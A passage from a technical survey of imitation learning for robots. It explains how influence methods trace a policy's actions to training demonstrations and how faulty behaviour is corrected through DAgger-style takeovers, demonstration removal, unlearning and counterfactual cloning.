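On RoboMimic, a set of simulated tasks, Agia and colleagues started with 300 demonstrations per task, recorded by people of varying skill. They scored the demonstrations using 100 rollouts, deleted those with the lowest scores and trained new diffusion policies on the rest, with a benefit that depended on the task.

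- **Lift.** About 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance.
- **Square.** Removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.
- **Transport.** Filtering helped most on this two-armed task. A variant that also penalised erratic influence scores did better than the published diffusion policy while using fewer than a third of the demonstrations.

Another method chose datasets with higher human quality ratings, but policies trained on CUPID's choices performed as well or better. Human ratings are therefore an unreliable guide to how a demonstration affects the policy.

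In TuckBox, a real robot had to put a recycling bin under a shelf. Eighty demonstrations showed sliding the bin into place, and 40 showed lifting it into position first. The researchers then redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The camera could not see this change. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Policies trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected lifted the bin more often and succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs.

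The sliding demonstrations explain why the robot slid the bin, but they explain the failure only when combined with the changed weight, which none of the recordings include. The same demonstrations would presumably have scored well before the change, so a low score reflects a demonstration's effect under the test conditions and doesn't mean that the demonstrator made a mistake.

The Bookshelf task tests whether influence can expose causal confusion. The robot has to pull out a book. A horizontal pull works if the book stands alone, but if another book lies on top, the robot has to pull vertically or the upper book falls.

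| Target book | Background | Correct pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Under another book | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Under another book | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

Each type of pull appears 60 times, but three-quarters of the demonstrations with a white background show a horizontal one. In tests with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when a book lay on top, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 runs (44%). After CUPID removed half of the demonstrations, including many of the horizontal pulls, success rose to 21 of 25 runs (84%).

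A competing method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to tell successful runs from failed ones. Agia and colleagues think it treated the stacked book as the cause of failure, since the book was present when the robot failed. CUPID instead identified the demonstrations from which the robot had learned the wrong pull.

Those demonstrations still don't show which feature misled the robot. Every horizontal pull in the data took place in front of a white background, so a list of influential horizontal pulls looks the same whether the robot responded to the background or tended to pull horizontally regardless. The researchers knew the answer because they had designed the task. An engineer with an unfamiliar dataset would have to notice that the listed demonstrations share a white background, then change the background to see whether the robot switched to a vertical pull.

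### Estimating influence by retraining

CUPID predicts the effect of a demonstration from the gradients of one trained policy. A datamodel learns it from many trained policies. In the basic version, engineers draw random subsets of the demonstrations, train a policy on each and measure how well it does. They then fit a linear formula,

predicted performance = Σ τᵢ over the demonstrations in the subset,

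in which τᵢ is the contribution of demonstration i. This treats training as a black box, so it needs no Hessian and no assumption about the shape of the loss.

The sum assumes that each demonstration always contributes the same amount, so a linear datamodel has to use one number for a demonstration whose effect depends on the rest of the data. In the earlier least-squares example, adding a pair (1, 1) changes the action by −0.9 if the only other pair is (2, 5), by −0.6 if the data already contain (2, 5) and the other (1, 1), and not at all if they contain only the other (1, 1).

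Training hundreds of large policies takes too much compute, so *DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) also uses a faster version. It differentiates through the whole training process to calculate how a small change in each demonstration's weight would alter the result. Unlike the standard influence formula, this doesn't require training to have ended at a minimum, but it still estimates the effect of removing a demonstration by extrapolating from a small change in its weight.

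Dass and colleagues also avoided rollouts by measuring performance as the loss on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task. On one simulated task, selecting data with this substitute led to only slightly lower success than selecting it with rollouts. The substitute may be less reliable elsewhere, since validation loss is often a poor guide to success. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares four kinds of policy and reports that, for diffusion and flow-matching policies, the loss and the error in the actions moved in opposite directions during training.

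DataMIL selects different recordings than a search for similar scenes would. For a robot absent from the existing data, it selected recordings of quite different-looking robots working at tables, and these improved the policy. The highest-scoring recordings also tended to look like the lowest-scoring ones. Dass and colleagues suggest that similar situations can involve very different actions, some of which help the policy and some of which harm it. Someone who explained an action by citing a similar-looking recording could therefore easily choose one that had pushed the policy away from that action.

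Scores for single training examples were noisy because training uses each example only a few times, so the researchers scored short stretches of movement in medium-sized datasets and whole demonstrations in large ones. These scores are more stable but less specific. For example, a score for a whole demonstration can't show whether the reach or the grasp mattered.

An earlier method, R2RISE, estimates the importance of ten-frame stretches of the demonstrations. In *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) repeatedly removed random stretches from demonstrations of two Atari games, trained a policy on the rest and recorded its game score. The importance of a stretch is essentially the average score of the policies trained on data that included it. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, many of the important frames showed the ball rebounding.

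To check the result, the researchers trained policies on only the most important or only the least important frames. With small amounts of data, the most important frames produced better policies in both games. In Breakout, the advantage disappeared once the policy was trained on more than about 60% of the frames.

R2RISE estimated the importance of 2,000 stretches from 100 retrained policies in each setting, so the scores for individual stretches are probably rough. They also explain a policy's overall performance rather than any single action. An engineer could adapt the method by recording what each retrained policy does in the situation of interest instead of its game score. A stretch's effect on that action would then be the average difference in behaviour between policies trained with it and without it.

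### Attributing an action to a kind of behaviour

People may find a kind of behaviour more informative than a numbered recording. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide recordings into short stretches and group the ones that are alike or often follow each other. In a submarine game called Seaquest, one group consists of moving left and another of refilling the oxygen supply. The researchers train a separate clone on each group. To explain an action of the main policy, they find the clone whose output is closest:

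attributed behaviour = the k that minimises ‖a − âₖ‖²,

where a is the policy's action and âₖ is the output of clone k in the same situation.

This can give a readable answer, such as "it is going up for oxygen". But the comparison measures how similar two outputs are, not what would happen without the group. If the submarine moves left both while exploring and on its way to the surface, the two clones may output nearly the same command, and a tiny difference will determine which behaviour is given as the explanation. The main policy might have learned the command from either group or from both. Removing a group and retraining would settle the question, and would take one training run per group, far fewer than one per demonstration.

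### Larger models and larger datasets in 2026

Three methods from 2026 changed the calculation to cope with noise, size and redundancy. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, left out the Hessian. They score a training pair by how closely its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of a held-out pair:

score(s, a) = the maximum over held-out pairs (s′, a′) of g(s′, a′) · g(s, a).

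Each g is a gradient scaled to length 1. The method takes the maximum so that only the most relevant held-out moment counts, since a moment of reaching is little help in judging how useful a grasp is. It then averages the scores within each demonstration.

In a simulated task with 100 successful and 100 failed demonstrations, 99.4% of the data the method kept came from successful demonstrations, compared with 67.8% for the best competing method. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.2% of runs, compared with 76.0% for the competing method's policy. On a real robot that had to grasp a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%, respectively.

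These are large improvements, but the score is further from measuring how the action would change if an example were left out. Scaling the gradients removes their size, so the score shows only the direction in which an example pushed the policy, not how hard. In the least-squares example, with a held-out pair such as (3, 9), the pair (2, 5) would score +1 and the others −1 each, although leaving out (2, 5) has five times the effect on the action.

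*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied influence functions to π0, which has billions of parameters. In a layer of a neural network, the gradient is the product of two much shorter lists of numbers, the layer's inputs and its error signals. ATHENA compresses both lists before multiplying them, then keeps only the most important directions in the Hessian. For 2,500 demonstrations of 50 tasks, this reduced the calculation from 8,054.6 to 25.7 GPU-hours. The method also scores each demonstration's effect on its own task and on the other tasks, and combines the two so that tasks with large gradients don't dominate the scores.

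π0 succeeded in 30.3% of simulated runs when trained on the half of the demonstrations selected by ATHENA, compared with 29.4% when trained on all of them. On six real tasks, training on a selected two-thirds of the demonstrations raised success from 60.0% to 68.0%, while training on a random two-thirds lowered it to 50.0%. Removing the tenth of the simulated demonstrations with the lowest scores for π0 also raised the average success of another model, π0.5, from 41.3% to 52.5%. ATHENA must therefore detect some properties of the demonstrations themselves, not only their effect on one policy.

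*TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores a demonstration's effect on each recorded run separately, because a single total doesn't show which runs the demonstration affected. Suppose demonstrations A and B each have a total score of 2 across two successful runs. If A's profile of scores is (2, 0) and B's is (0, 2), they support different runs and complement each other. Another demonstration with the profile (2, 0) would mostly repeat A. TUCO selects demonstrations with high totals whose profiles differ from those of the demonstrations it has already chosen.

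For three real-robot tasks, the researchers chose 600 of 1,200 simulated demonstrations and combined them with ten successful real runs. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Choice of simulated demonstrations | Peg | StackCube | CupCake |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 | 17.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Random 600 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 12.5 |
| CUPID | 75 | 65 | 80 |
| DataMIL | 22.5 | 65 | 100 |
| TUCO | 82.5 | 75 | 100 |

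CUPID did far better than DataMIL on Peg and worse on CupCake, although both estimate how training data affect a policy. They measure the effect on different quantities, so neither is necessarily wrong, but an engineer who used both methods could get quite different lists of the demonstrations that mattered.

TUCO's profiles come closer to an explanation than a single total does. They can show, for example, that a demonstration supported the run in which the robot approached from the left but had little effect on the other runs. Zhu and colleagues used the profiles only to choose data.

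### Why better data selection is not enough

The evidence for these methods consists mostly of higher success rates after removing or adding data. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about which data help, but much weaker evidence for a statement such as "the robot reached left because of demonstration 12".

Choosing training data requires less accuracy than explaining an action. Agia and colleagues point out that scores only need to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, and their precise values don't matter. If a method deletes 100 demonstrations, 70 of which were harmful, the policy may improve a lot even though 30 of the judgments were wrong. Similarly, the usefulness scores of Li and colleagues picked out a helpful group of five demonstrations but were unreliable for single demonstrations.

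Flawed recordings also aren't necessarily the influential ones. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) examined seven measures of demonstration quality and found that two of them could detect flaws equally well and still lead to policies of very different quality. In Bookshelf, the harmful demonstrations had no flaws. Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, adds that if flawed recordings differ systematically in length from good ones, any measure that averages or adds up features over time will partly reflect length. The demonstration with the phone call lasts 50 seconds instead of 20, so a method that adds up scores over time might correctly pick it out, but only because of its length.

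The quantities also differ from one study to the next, and few of them are single actions.

| Method | What the score is about |
|---|---|
| CUPID's action influence | The probability of one action |
| CUPID's overall score, ATHENA | Success over many runs |
| TUCO | The probability of each recorded run |
| DataMIL, Quality over Quantity | The loss on held-out demonstrations |
| R2RISE | The average game score |
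| Clusters of behaviour | The similarity of one action to the output of a clone |

CUPID's action influence is the only measure that estimates how removing a demonstration would change a particular action. Agia and colleagues used it to calculate the overall score, but did not compare its estimates for individual actions with the results of retraining.

### Demonstrations that act together

Leaving out one demonstration at a time can miss a cause. Suppose the phone rang at the same point in two of the fifty cup demonstrations, so that halfway to the shelf there are 3,000 readings of "stay still" and 250 of "keep moving". Deleting one of the two leaves 1,500 "stay still" readings and 245 "keep moving" readings, so a policy trained on the absolute error would stop there anyway. Deleting either demonstration alone doesn't change the action, even with exact retraining, but deleting both lets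 the robot keep moving.

Large datasets often contain many demonstrations of the same behaviour. If 200 recordings show people opening a drawer in the same way, leaving out any one of them will change almost nothing. The action depends on all 200 together, but an engineer who removed them one at a time might conclude that none of them matters. It would be more accurate to cite the whole group, and the engineer could test that claim by training the policy without it.

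Agia and colleagues estimate a group's effect by adding up the scores of its individual demonstrations, and they acknowledge that this ignores interactions. In the least-squares example, the separate estimates for the two pairs (1, 1) add up to 1.0, while the actual effect of removing both is 1.5. This error can grow as the group makes up more of the relevant data. TUCO accounts for overlap when it chooses demonstrations, but its profiles come from estimates for one demonstration at a time.

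### Data outside the analysis

Ranking demonstrations by their influence on an action always puts one first, even if the real cause isn't among them. Xu and colleagues analysed 9.34 hours of simulated demonstrations for π0, which had already been trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, so their scores cover less than a thousandth of the robot data. They say that estimates from fine-tuning may not carry over to pretraining, which they leave to future work.

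When a fine-tuned VLA grasps a mug by the handle, the grasp may come from pretraining, and the most influential fine-tuning demonstration may have changed the movement by only a few millimetres. The size of the influence could reveal this, but several methods report only ranks or scaled scores. A simple check is to give the same observation to the model from before fine-tuning. If that model already reaches for the handle, the fine-tuning demonstrations are not the main reason. The result is harder to interpret when the new robot needs a different kind of command, because the earlier model's output may then be meaningless.

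When a policy keeps learning from its own attempts, removing a demonstration also changes the experience the policy later collects. *RL-IF* (2026) includes this indirect effect in its influence estimates for reinforcement learning. In a small grid game, its scores had an average correlation of 0.69 with the effects of deleting data, measured with 256 retraining runs, compared with 0.54 for a simpler method that ignored the indirect effect. For robot models that combine cloning with reinforcement learning, a score based only on the original demonstrations omits their influence on later experience.

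### Checking an explanation by retraining

Retraining can test an explanation of a single action, but the result also depends on chance because training starts from random parameters and shuffles the data. Two policies trained on the same demonstrations may therefore act differently. Lee and colleagues ranked the same demonstrations with three random seeds. The agreement corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.66 between two rankings, which was higher than for the methods they compared. It was still far from perfect, so a demonstration ranked first after one training run may rank lower after the next.

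The question of how a neural policy would have acted without a given demonstration has no single answer. An engineer can ask how the present parameters would shift if the demonstration were removed, which an influence function estimates, or how policies trained without it would act on average.

1. Save the observation that led to the action, and rank the demonstrations by their action influence.
2. Delete the five highest-ranked demonstrations and train several policies with different random seeds.
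3. Do the same with all the demonstrations, with five random ones deleted, and with the five most similar ones deleted.
4. Give every policy the saved observation and compare the actions, with many draws for each policy if it uses random noise.

If the action changes much more after step 2 than after the comparisons in step 3, the cited demonstrations influenced it. The comparison with the most similar demonstrations shows whether the influence scores add anything to an ordinary similarity search.

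Such a test can require many training runs. Suppose deleting a demonstration lowers the probability that the robot reaches left from 60% to 55%, while changing only the random seed varies that probability with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Measuring the difference with a standard error of 2.5 points takes 32 policies trained with the demonstration and 32 without it. Deleting a group of demonstrations usually has a larger effect, which takes fewer runs to detect.

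One recent experiment comes close to this test for a large model. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) identifies an internal feature of π0.5 that becomes active when a robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers used this feature to find similar moments in DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. They then retrained the model without those moments and compared the result with what happened when they instead removed the same number of frames chosen by TRAK, by similarity or at random.

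They measured the robot's overall success and how long it took to reopen its gripper after a failed grasp. They report that this kind of selection can target a specific behaviour while preserving overall performance. An engineer could use such a result to say that the robot recovers from missed grasps partly because people did so in those recordings. The result wouldn't show which recording made the robot reopen its gripper on a particular attempt, and if the robot learned this recovery from hundreds of recordings, there may be no single one responsible.

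## Correcting a cloned policy

An engineer who has traced the robot's pause to the phone call still has to remove the pause. In a hand-written program, they could change the rule responsible, but in a neural policy the pause depends on a huge number of parameters that also control the rest of the movement. Changing any one of them would make almost no difference. In a VLA, the cause may also be spread across several parts. *VLA-Forget* (2026) names three: the network that processes images, the layers that connect images to language, and the part that chooses actions. Editing only the image network could stop the policy recognising the sight that triggers a bad habit but leave the tendency to perform it.

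Deleting the phone-call recording doesn't help by itself, because a neural policy keeps a demonstration's influence until somebody refits it. Refitting can also damage the robot's good behaviour, because new data change the same parameters that produce it. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated an arm that placed objects on a shelf and succeeded in 92% of runs. After two simulated users corrected it to suit their preferences, such as where on the shelf the object should go, its success rate fell to 60%, although the users' own movements almost always worked.

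More demonstrations of the usual kind may not help, because good demonstrators seldom make the mistakes the robot must recover from. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer a video-game kart on a track floating in space. Extra laps by the human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. In another game, their cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so no recording showed how to get free.

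### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in 2011 to collect the missing examples.

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that performs best in validation.

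If the gripper drifts two centimetres to the left of its usual path, the expert labels that situation "move back to the right". The next policy is then trained on an example of returning to the path.

With J, u and T as in the bounds for plain cloning, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the average error of the best single policy on the situations from all the rounds. The extra cost therefore grows in proportion to the length of the task if the robot can recover from its mistakes. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have. It also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT. A 100-step task in which one mistake adds at most five steps would need about 500 rounds, ignoring constants.

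In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough. The kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never fell after 15. But the expert had to label about 1,000 new situations each round. At five labels a second, 20 rounds take 67 minutes of steering. Labelling is also awkward because the policy drives the kart, which doesn't respond to the expert's joystick. In the other game, a planning program acted as the expert, so labelling took no human effort.

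### Taking over during a run

Most recent methods let a person take the controls. In HG-DAgger, the person watches the robot and takes over when it starts to go wrong, and the robot learns from what the person does. The person can now see the effect of each command and doesn't have to label the rest of the run. In ThriftyDAgger, as Gao and colleagues describe it, the robot asks for help when several policies disagree or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task. It won't ask if the policies agree on a wrong action and it overestimates its chance of success.

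Corrections can raise a policy's success rate substantially. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) reports that three rounds of corrections raised a two-armed robot's success at folding clothes from 58% to 74%, 82% and then 93%. *EgoSteer* (2026) reports an increase from 22.5% to 62.5% after 8.3 hours of DAgger, and the robot's ability to recover carried over to unfamiliar tasks. The folding result doesn't show whether the robot got worse at other tasks.

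Some of this improvement could come from having more data. More ordinary demonstrations also helped with folding, raising success from 34% with 30 hours to 84% with 120 hours. A fair test therefore needs equal amounts of data. *DreamVLA* (2026) makes this comparison for a simulated humanoid, with 800 recorded runs in each case. Success rates on four tasks were 54%, 60%, 69% and 18% after three rounds of DAgger, compared with 0%, 54%, 57% and 0% with ordinary expert runs alone. Each figure comes from 100 test runs, so the differences on the second and third tasks could partly be chance, but those on the first and fourth are too large for that.

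*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for robots with many-jointed hands. On four tasks, adding 50 or 100 corrections to 200 demonstrations improved success more than adding the same number of demonstrations. In a fifth task, rotating a marker in the hand, nobody could take over from the policy to correct it.

When a person steps in during a run, only that person's steps go into the training data. Suppose the gripper drifts left for two seconds before the person takes over. *RePO-VLA* (2026) warns against treating those two seconds as expert behaviour, since the policy would learn to drift as well as to recover. *RaC* (2025) tells the person to follow each recovery with a correction that continues the task, and to end the run when the takeover is over.

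For policies that predict actions in chunks, *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) counts a chunk as a complete correction only if a human action is available at every step. With 50-step chunks, a takeover of L steps therefore gives L − 49 complete corrections. At 50 commands a second, a two-second takeover gives 51, and one of less than a second gives none.

Some people nudge the robot without taking full control. Pathak and Krishna model the recorded action as

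a = (1 − α)a_robot + αa_person,

where α is the strength of the nudge. Suppose the robot steers left past the post (−1), the person wants it to go right (+1), and α is 0.3. The recorded action is then 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. This "correction" still steers left, and training on it teaches the robot a weaker version of the mistake.

All these methods take up people's time. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) argues that human corrections are expensive to scale because people must repeatedly monitor the robot and intervene. After a failure, it instead has AI coding agents write programs that demonstrate the correct behaviour.

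### Removing or reweighting demonstrations

If bad demonstrations caused the fault, the most direct repair is to retrain the policy without them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, 2026) tested this on a real arm with 130 demonstrations of placing a cup. In 30 of them, the demonstrator deliberately released the cup in the wrong place. They trained π0.5 and ACT, the chunking policy that Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced with ALOHA. The table gives the number of successes in 20 runs and includes three repairs that take less computation than retraining.

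| Policy | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 130 demonstrations | 5 | 2 |
| Retrained without the 30 bad ones | 20 | 19 |
| Edited towards good actions | 18 | 17 |
| Briefly trained further on good demonstrations | 9 | 18 |
| Trained to fit the bad demonstrations worse | 7 | 8 |

Less than a quarter of the demonstrations were bad, but they made both policies fail in most runs. Retraining without them almost completely fixed the fault, but the researchers already knew which ones to remove. They also tested the policies one after another, so changes in the set-up may have affected the smaller differences. The experiment involved only one task, so it can't show whether performance fell on others.

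When the engineer doesn't know which recordings are bad, influence scores can help identify them. For example, selecting recordings with CUPID raised the success rate on the bookshelf task from 44% to 84%.

Removing demonstrations can also take away useful data. Wang, Lei and colleagues (*Behavior Uncloning*, 2026) used a simulated task with four routes between pillars and retrained policies on demonstrations of one route at a time. The robot took the desired route and reached the goal in 72.5% of runs, up from 21.5%. However, it reached the goal by any route in 75% of runs, down from 86%. Demonstrations of the unwanted routes had probably also taught it how to move around pillars.

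Reweighting a demonstration is a milder alternative to removing it. Gao and colleagues mention Sirius, which weights recorded steps by how trustworthy they appear from the history of human interventions. If the phone-call demonstration is given half weight, its "stay still" readings halfway to the shelf count as 750, against about 248 "keep moving" readings. A policy trained on the absolute error still stops there, and moves only if the weight falls below about 0.16. With the squared error, halving the weight raises the speed there from a seventh to a quarter of normal. These calculations are no substitute for a robot experiment, and no one seems to have tested a policy before and after reweighting a known bad demonstration.

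### Editing a retrieval policy's demonstrations

Retrieval policies should be much easier to correct, because they retrieve from the recordings during every run. Adang and colleagues present this as an advantage of BPC, which takes at most two minutes to refit. An engineer could cut the thirty seconds of stillness from the phone-call demonstration and keep the rest, which is a good example of shelving a cup.

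A history that spans the cut would join two moments that were thirty seconds apart. The engineer could prevent this by storing the two halves as separate demonstrations, since BPC never builds a history across two demonstrations. They should also refit the distance and the correction.

No one seems to have published a retrieval policy's success rates before and after such an edit, or measured the edit's effect on other tasks. The argument that correction is easy therefore rests on how the policy works. An edit could also fail. Without the still frames, BPC might match the halfway point to another unsuitable moment, and deleting a whole demonstration could leave some situations without a good match.

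### Removing an effect without full retraining

Full retraining can take many hours and requires the original data. Unlearning methods are meant to produce the same result by changing the parameters of the finished policy. Wang and colleagues developed one called MoRE for policies that have learned several ways of doing a task, one of which is undesirable. For example, a robot may have learned to hand over a knife either handle first or blade first.

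A small classifier first learns to tell from the policy's internal features or predicted actions which way the robot is about to choose. The engineer then trains the policy briefly on the loss

cloning loss on the wanted examples + γ × (−ln q),

where q is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wanted behaviour and γ sets the strength of the edit. The second term applies only to unwanted examples in which the robot doesn't yet seem committed. Once the blade is pointing at the person, it is too late to choose the handle. After the edit, the engineer discards the classifier.

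The figures below are percentages. The first three columns count only runs that reached the goal in the wanted way.

| Simulated task | Original | After MoRE | Retrained on wanted examples | Reached the goal in any way, before and after MoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 50.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 → 98.7 |
| Push-Wall | 37.0 | 80.7 | 78.0 | 74.0 → 80.7 |
| Push-Pillars | 21.5 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 86.0 → 80.7 |
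| Four-legged robot | 50.0 | 84.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 → 84.7 |

The low starting scores mostly reflect the choice of route. A policy that always reaches the goal but takes each of two routes half the time scores 50%. MoRE changed the choice of route with fewer than 500 training steps. However, the four-legged robot, which had always reached its goal before, then failed to reach it in about 15% of runs.

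MoRE requires someone to label examples as wanted or unwanted. These examples can be runs of the policy itself rather than the original demonstrations. With 100 labelled runs, success on Push-T rose from 48% to 88%.

The edit that Li and colleagues tested on the cup task works in a similar way. It changes the policy at the moments where the bad demonstrations depart from the good ones, which make up 8.6% of the frames in the bad demonstrations. The edit restored most of the lost success but did not remove all traces of the bad demonstrations. A test based on the policy's loss still distinguished them perfectly from similar recordings outside the training data, as it had before the edit. The same test did little better than chance on a policy retrained without them. The remaining traces matter if a demonstrator has withdrawn consent. They also mean that a robot may behave correctly in tests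 and the fault could still reappear in a situation nobody tested. Despite its fault, even the unedited π0.5 placed the cup correctly from two of the twenty starting positions.

Such edits work only where good and bad demonstrations reach the same situation and then diverge. Li and colleagues found too few of these moments in a version of Push-T. In a separate comparison of 14 unlearning methods in simulation, 13 severely reduced the robot's success.

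Removing one person's corrections is harder still, because each correction changes the robot that the next person sees. Pathak and Krishna used programs as users, so they could rerun the whole history without one user and compare the resulting robot with the one each removal method produced. When users had taken full control, repeating the remaining training sessions in their original order reproduced the rerun robot as closely as random variation allowed. Mixing the same data together and retraining in one pass did not, because the order of training matters. When users had only nudged the robot, no method worked, because other users' recorded corrections contained actions the robot had learned from the user being removed.

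Continuing to train a robot without one of its users removed only part of that user's influence. In one simulated task, a user had taught the robot to prefer one of two gaps in a wall. It used that gap 66 percentage points more often than a robot the user had never trained. Eight more rounds of training with other users reduced the difference to 10 points, where it stayed because training kept reusing the old corrections. Also deleting those corrections reduced it to 1 point.

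### Reinforcement learning after cloning

Reinforcement learning needs a score for the result, but it doesn't need a list of bad demonstrations or a person who can show the right action. Gao and colleagues suggest it for tasks in which expert actions are hard to obtain and outcomes are easy to check. The researchers also chose it for rotating the marker.

*PathTime-VLA* (2026) compares policies before and after reinforcement learning on three tasks. With cloning and DAgger alone, the robot succeeded in 57 of 60 runs. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded in 58 with advantage-weighted regression and 55 with a deep Q-network. The main benefit was speed, as successful runs took 30% to 48% less time with the Q-network. Because the success rate was already so high, the experiment provides little evidence about repairing a serious fault. It also doesn't measure whether performance got worse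 on other tasks.

The reward also has to be lower when the fault occurs. If the reward is only for shelving the cup, a robot that waits thirty seconds first earns as much as a prompt one. Similarly, reinforcement learning would not stop a robot from handing over a knife blade first unless the reward penalised doing so. A penalty for each second would discourage the thirty-second pause, even if nobody knew about the phone call. But a policy that always outputs "stay still" at the halfway point never tries moving, so it can't learn that moving earns more. The engineer would have to add some random movement.

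### Counter-BC

Another approach keeps every demonstration but doesn't take the recorded actions literally. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that teachers have a fairly simple policy in mind and that their mistakes make it look more complicated. Their method, Counter-BC, lets the robot replace each recorded action a with any action a′ within a distance Δ of it. The loss is

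L = Σ over recorded pairs (s, a) Σ over a′ near a of −π̂(a′ | s) ln π(a′ | s),

where π̂ is the policy's own probability for a′, rescaled so that the probabilities of the nearby actions sum to 1. The loss is low when the policy confidently chooses one action in that range, whichever it is. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so the policy usually settles on actions that vary smoothly from one situation to the next. With Δ = 0, the method is ordinary cloning.

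Suppose three people steer by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in nearly the same situation, and Δ is 0.4. Every command from 0.4 to 0.6 is within Δ of all three, so the policy can choose whichever fits best with neighbouring situations.

Sagheb and Losey had 20 people each spend two minutes teaching a real robot arm to play air hockey. They trained policies on samples containing 10 to 160 seconds of this data. Policies trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often on average than those trained with ordinary cloning or two other methods for imperfect demonstrations. On a standard simulated task of moving a can, using recordings by six people of varying skill, Counter-BC's success rate was 21% higher, in relative terms, than ordinary cloning's. Training took about five times as long. The researchers compared policies trained from scratch, so they didn't test whether Counter-BC can repair a known fault without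 harming other behaviour.

In Counter-BC, the designer chooses Δ, which limits how far a teacher's intended action may be from the recorded one. Training then selects an action within that limit, with no input from the teachers about what they intended. Sagheb and Losey recommend values of Δ between 0.2 and 0.5, with larger ones for less skilled teachers.

The phone call shows how much the choice of Δ can matter. Let 0 stand for "stay still" and 1 for normal speed. With Δ = 0.4, no speed is close enough to both kinds of reading at the halfway point. Most of the readings there are "stay still", so the robot will probably stop or creep along. With Δ = 0.5, half speed is close enough to all of them, so the robot could pass at that speed. No demonstrator intended this, because one wanted to answer the phone and the others wanted to keep going.

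The method can also keep a mistake that all the teachers made, because a shared mistake looks like a simple and consistent policy. It may remove a rare action chosen for a good reason, such as slowing down before grasping a glass. Sagheb and Losey acknowledge that too large a Δ can make the result worse than ordinary cloning. They also expect the policy to learn only one behaviour when several are right or when teachers have different goals. In the corridor, always passing the post on the right would be fine. But if half the teachers wanted the cup on the shelf and half wanted it in the sink, the robot would probably learn only one of these tasks.

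A designer could check the result by listing the recorded actions that differ most from the policy's output and asking the demonstrators about them. The list would also help explain the robot's actions, because "the robot did this because the demonstrator did" is no longer accurate if Counter-BC has replaced what the demonstrator did.

### When an explanation changes the repair

When a robot goes wrong, a person can take over, show it what to do and retrain it. This can raise the robot's success rate even if nobody knows why it failed. An explanation of the failure is worth the effort when it leads to a better choice of correction or one that takes less work.

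Suppose the robot sometimes closes its gripper beside the cup and then carries nothing to the shelf. A search through the demonstrations finds only successful grasps. The robot moves on to the shelf because everyone in the recordings did so after closing the gripper, which was correct because they were holding the cup. Deleting the most influential demonstrations would remove good examples of grasping. The robot needs new data in which the gripper is empty and a person opens it, moves back and tries again. Takeovers provide this data, but more demonstrations by people who never miss would not.

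For the pause halfway to the shelf, the search finds a recording in which the arm makes the same pause. Cutting those thirty seconds from the recording and retraining the policy solves the problem without any new data. An engineer who didn't know about the recording might collect more good demonstrations, but each one adds only five "keep moving" readings at the halfway point. If the policy is trained on the absolute error, it would take more than 250 new demonstrations to outnumber the 1,500 "stay still" readings. Takeovers that move the arm past that point at normal speed would add equally few readings.

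Even a rough explanation can help with this choice. Pathak and Krishna tested whether a log of corrections can be used to identify who taught a robot a particular behaviour. With six simulated users, ranking them by removing each one in turn was no more accurate than counting their corrections. But when one of three users was clearly harmful, ranking by removal identified that user in 85% to 95% of cases, which would often be enough to decide whose corrections to remove.

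## Other kinds of explanation and what people learn from them

An engineer can also try to explain a robot's action without looking at the training demonstrations. The table compares four such explanations against a supporting demonstration on each of the three questions about an action.

| Explanation | What produced the action? | Was it right? | What would have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting demonstration | Partly, if the policy used it | No | Only after an edit or retraining |
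| Map of the inputs that mattered | Partly | No | Suggests what to test |
| Score for a human concept | Partly | No | Suggests a direction, for concepts somebody tests |
| Internal features | Partly | No | Yes, for changes made inside the model |
| Reason stated in words | Only if the action depends on the words | Possibly, if the reason is true | Only if the action depends on the words |

### Which inputs mattered

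Input attribution divides responsibility for a policy's output among its inputs, often as a heat map over the camera image. Kim and Choi (2023), in *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, applied it to policies for simulated arms and a real one. One of their methods starts from the motor commands and works back through the network. Each unit j passes its relevance Rⱼ to the units that feed it, in proportion to their positive contributions:

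Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺) Rⱼ,

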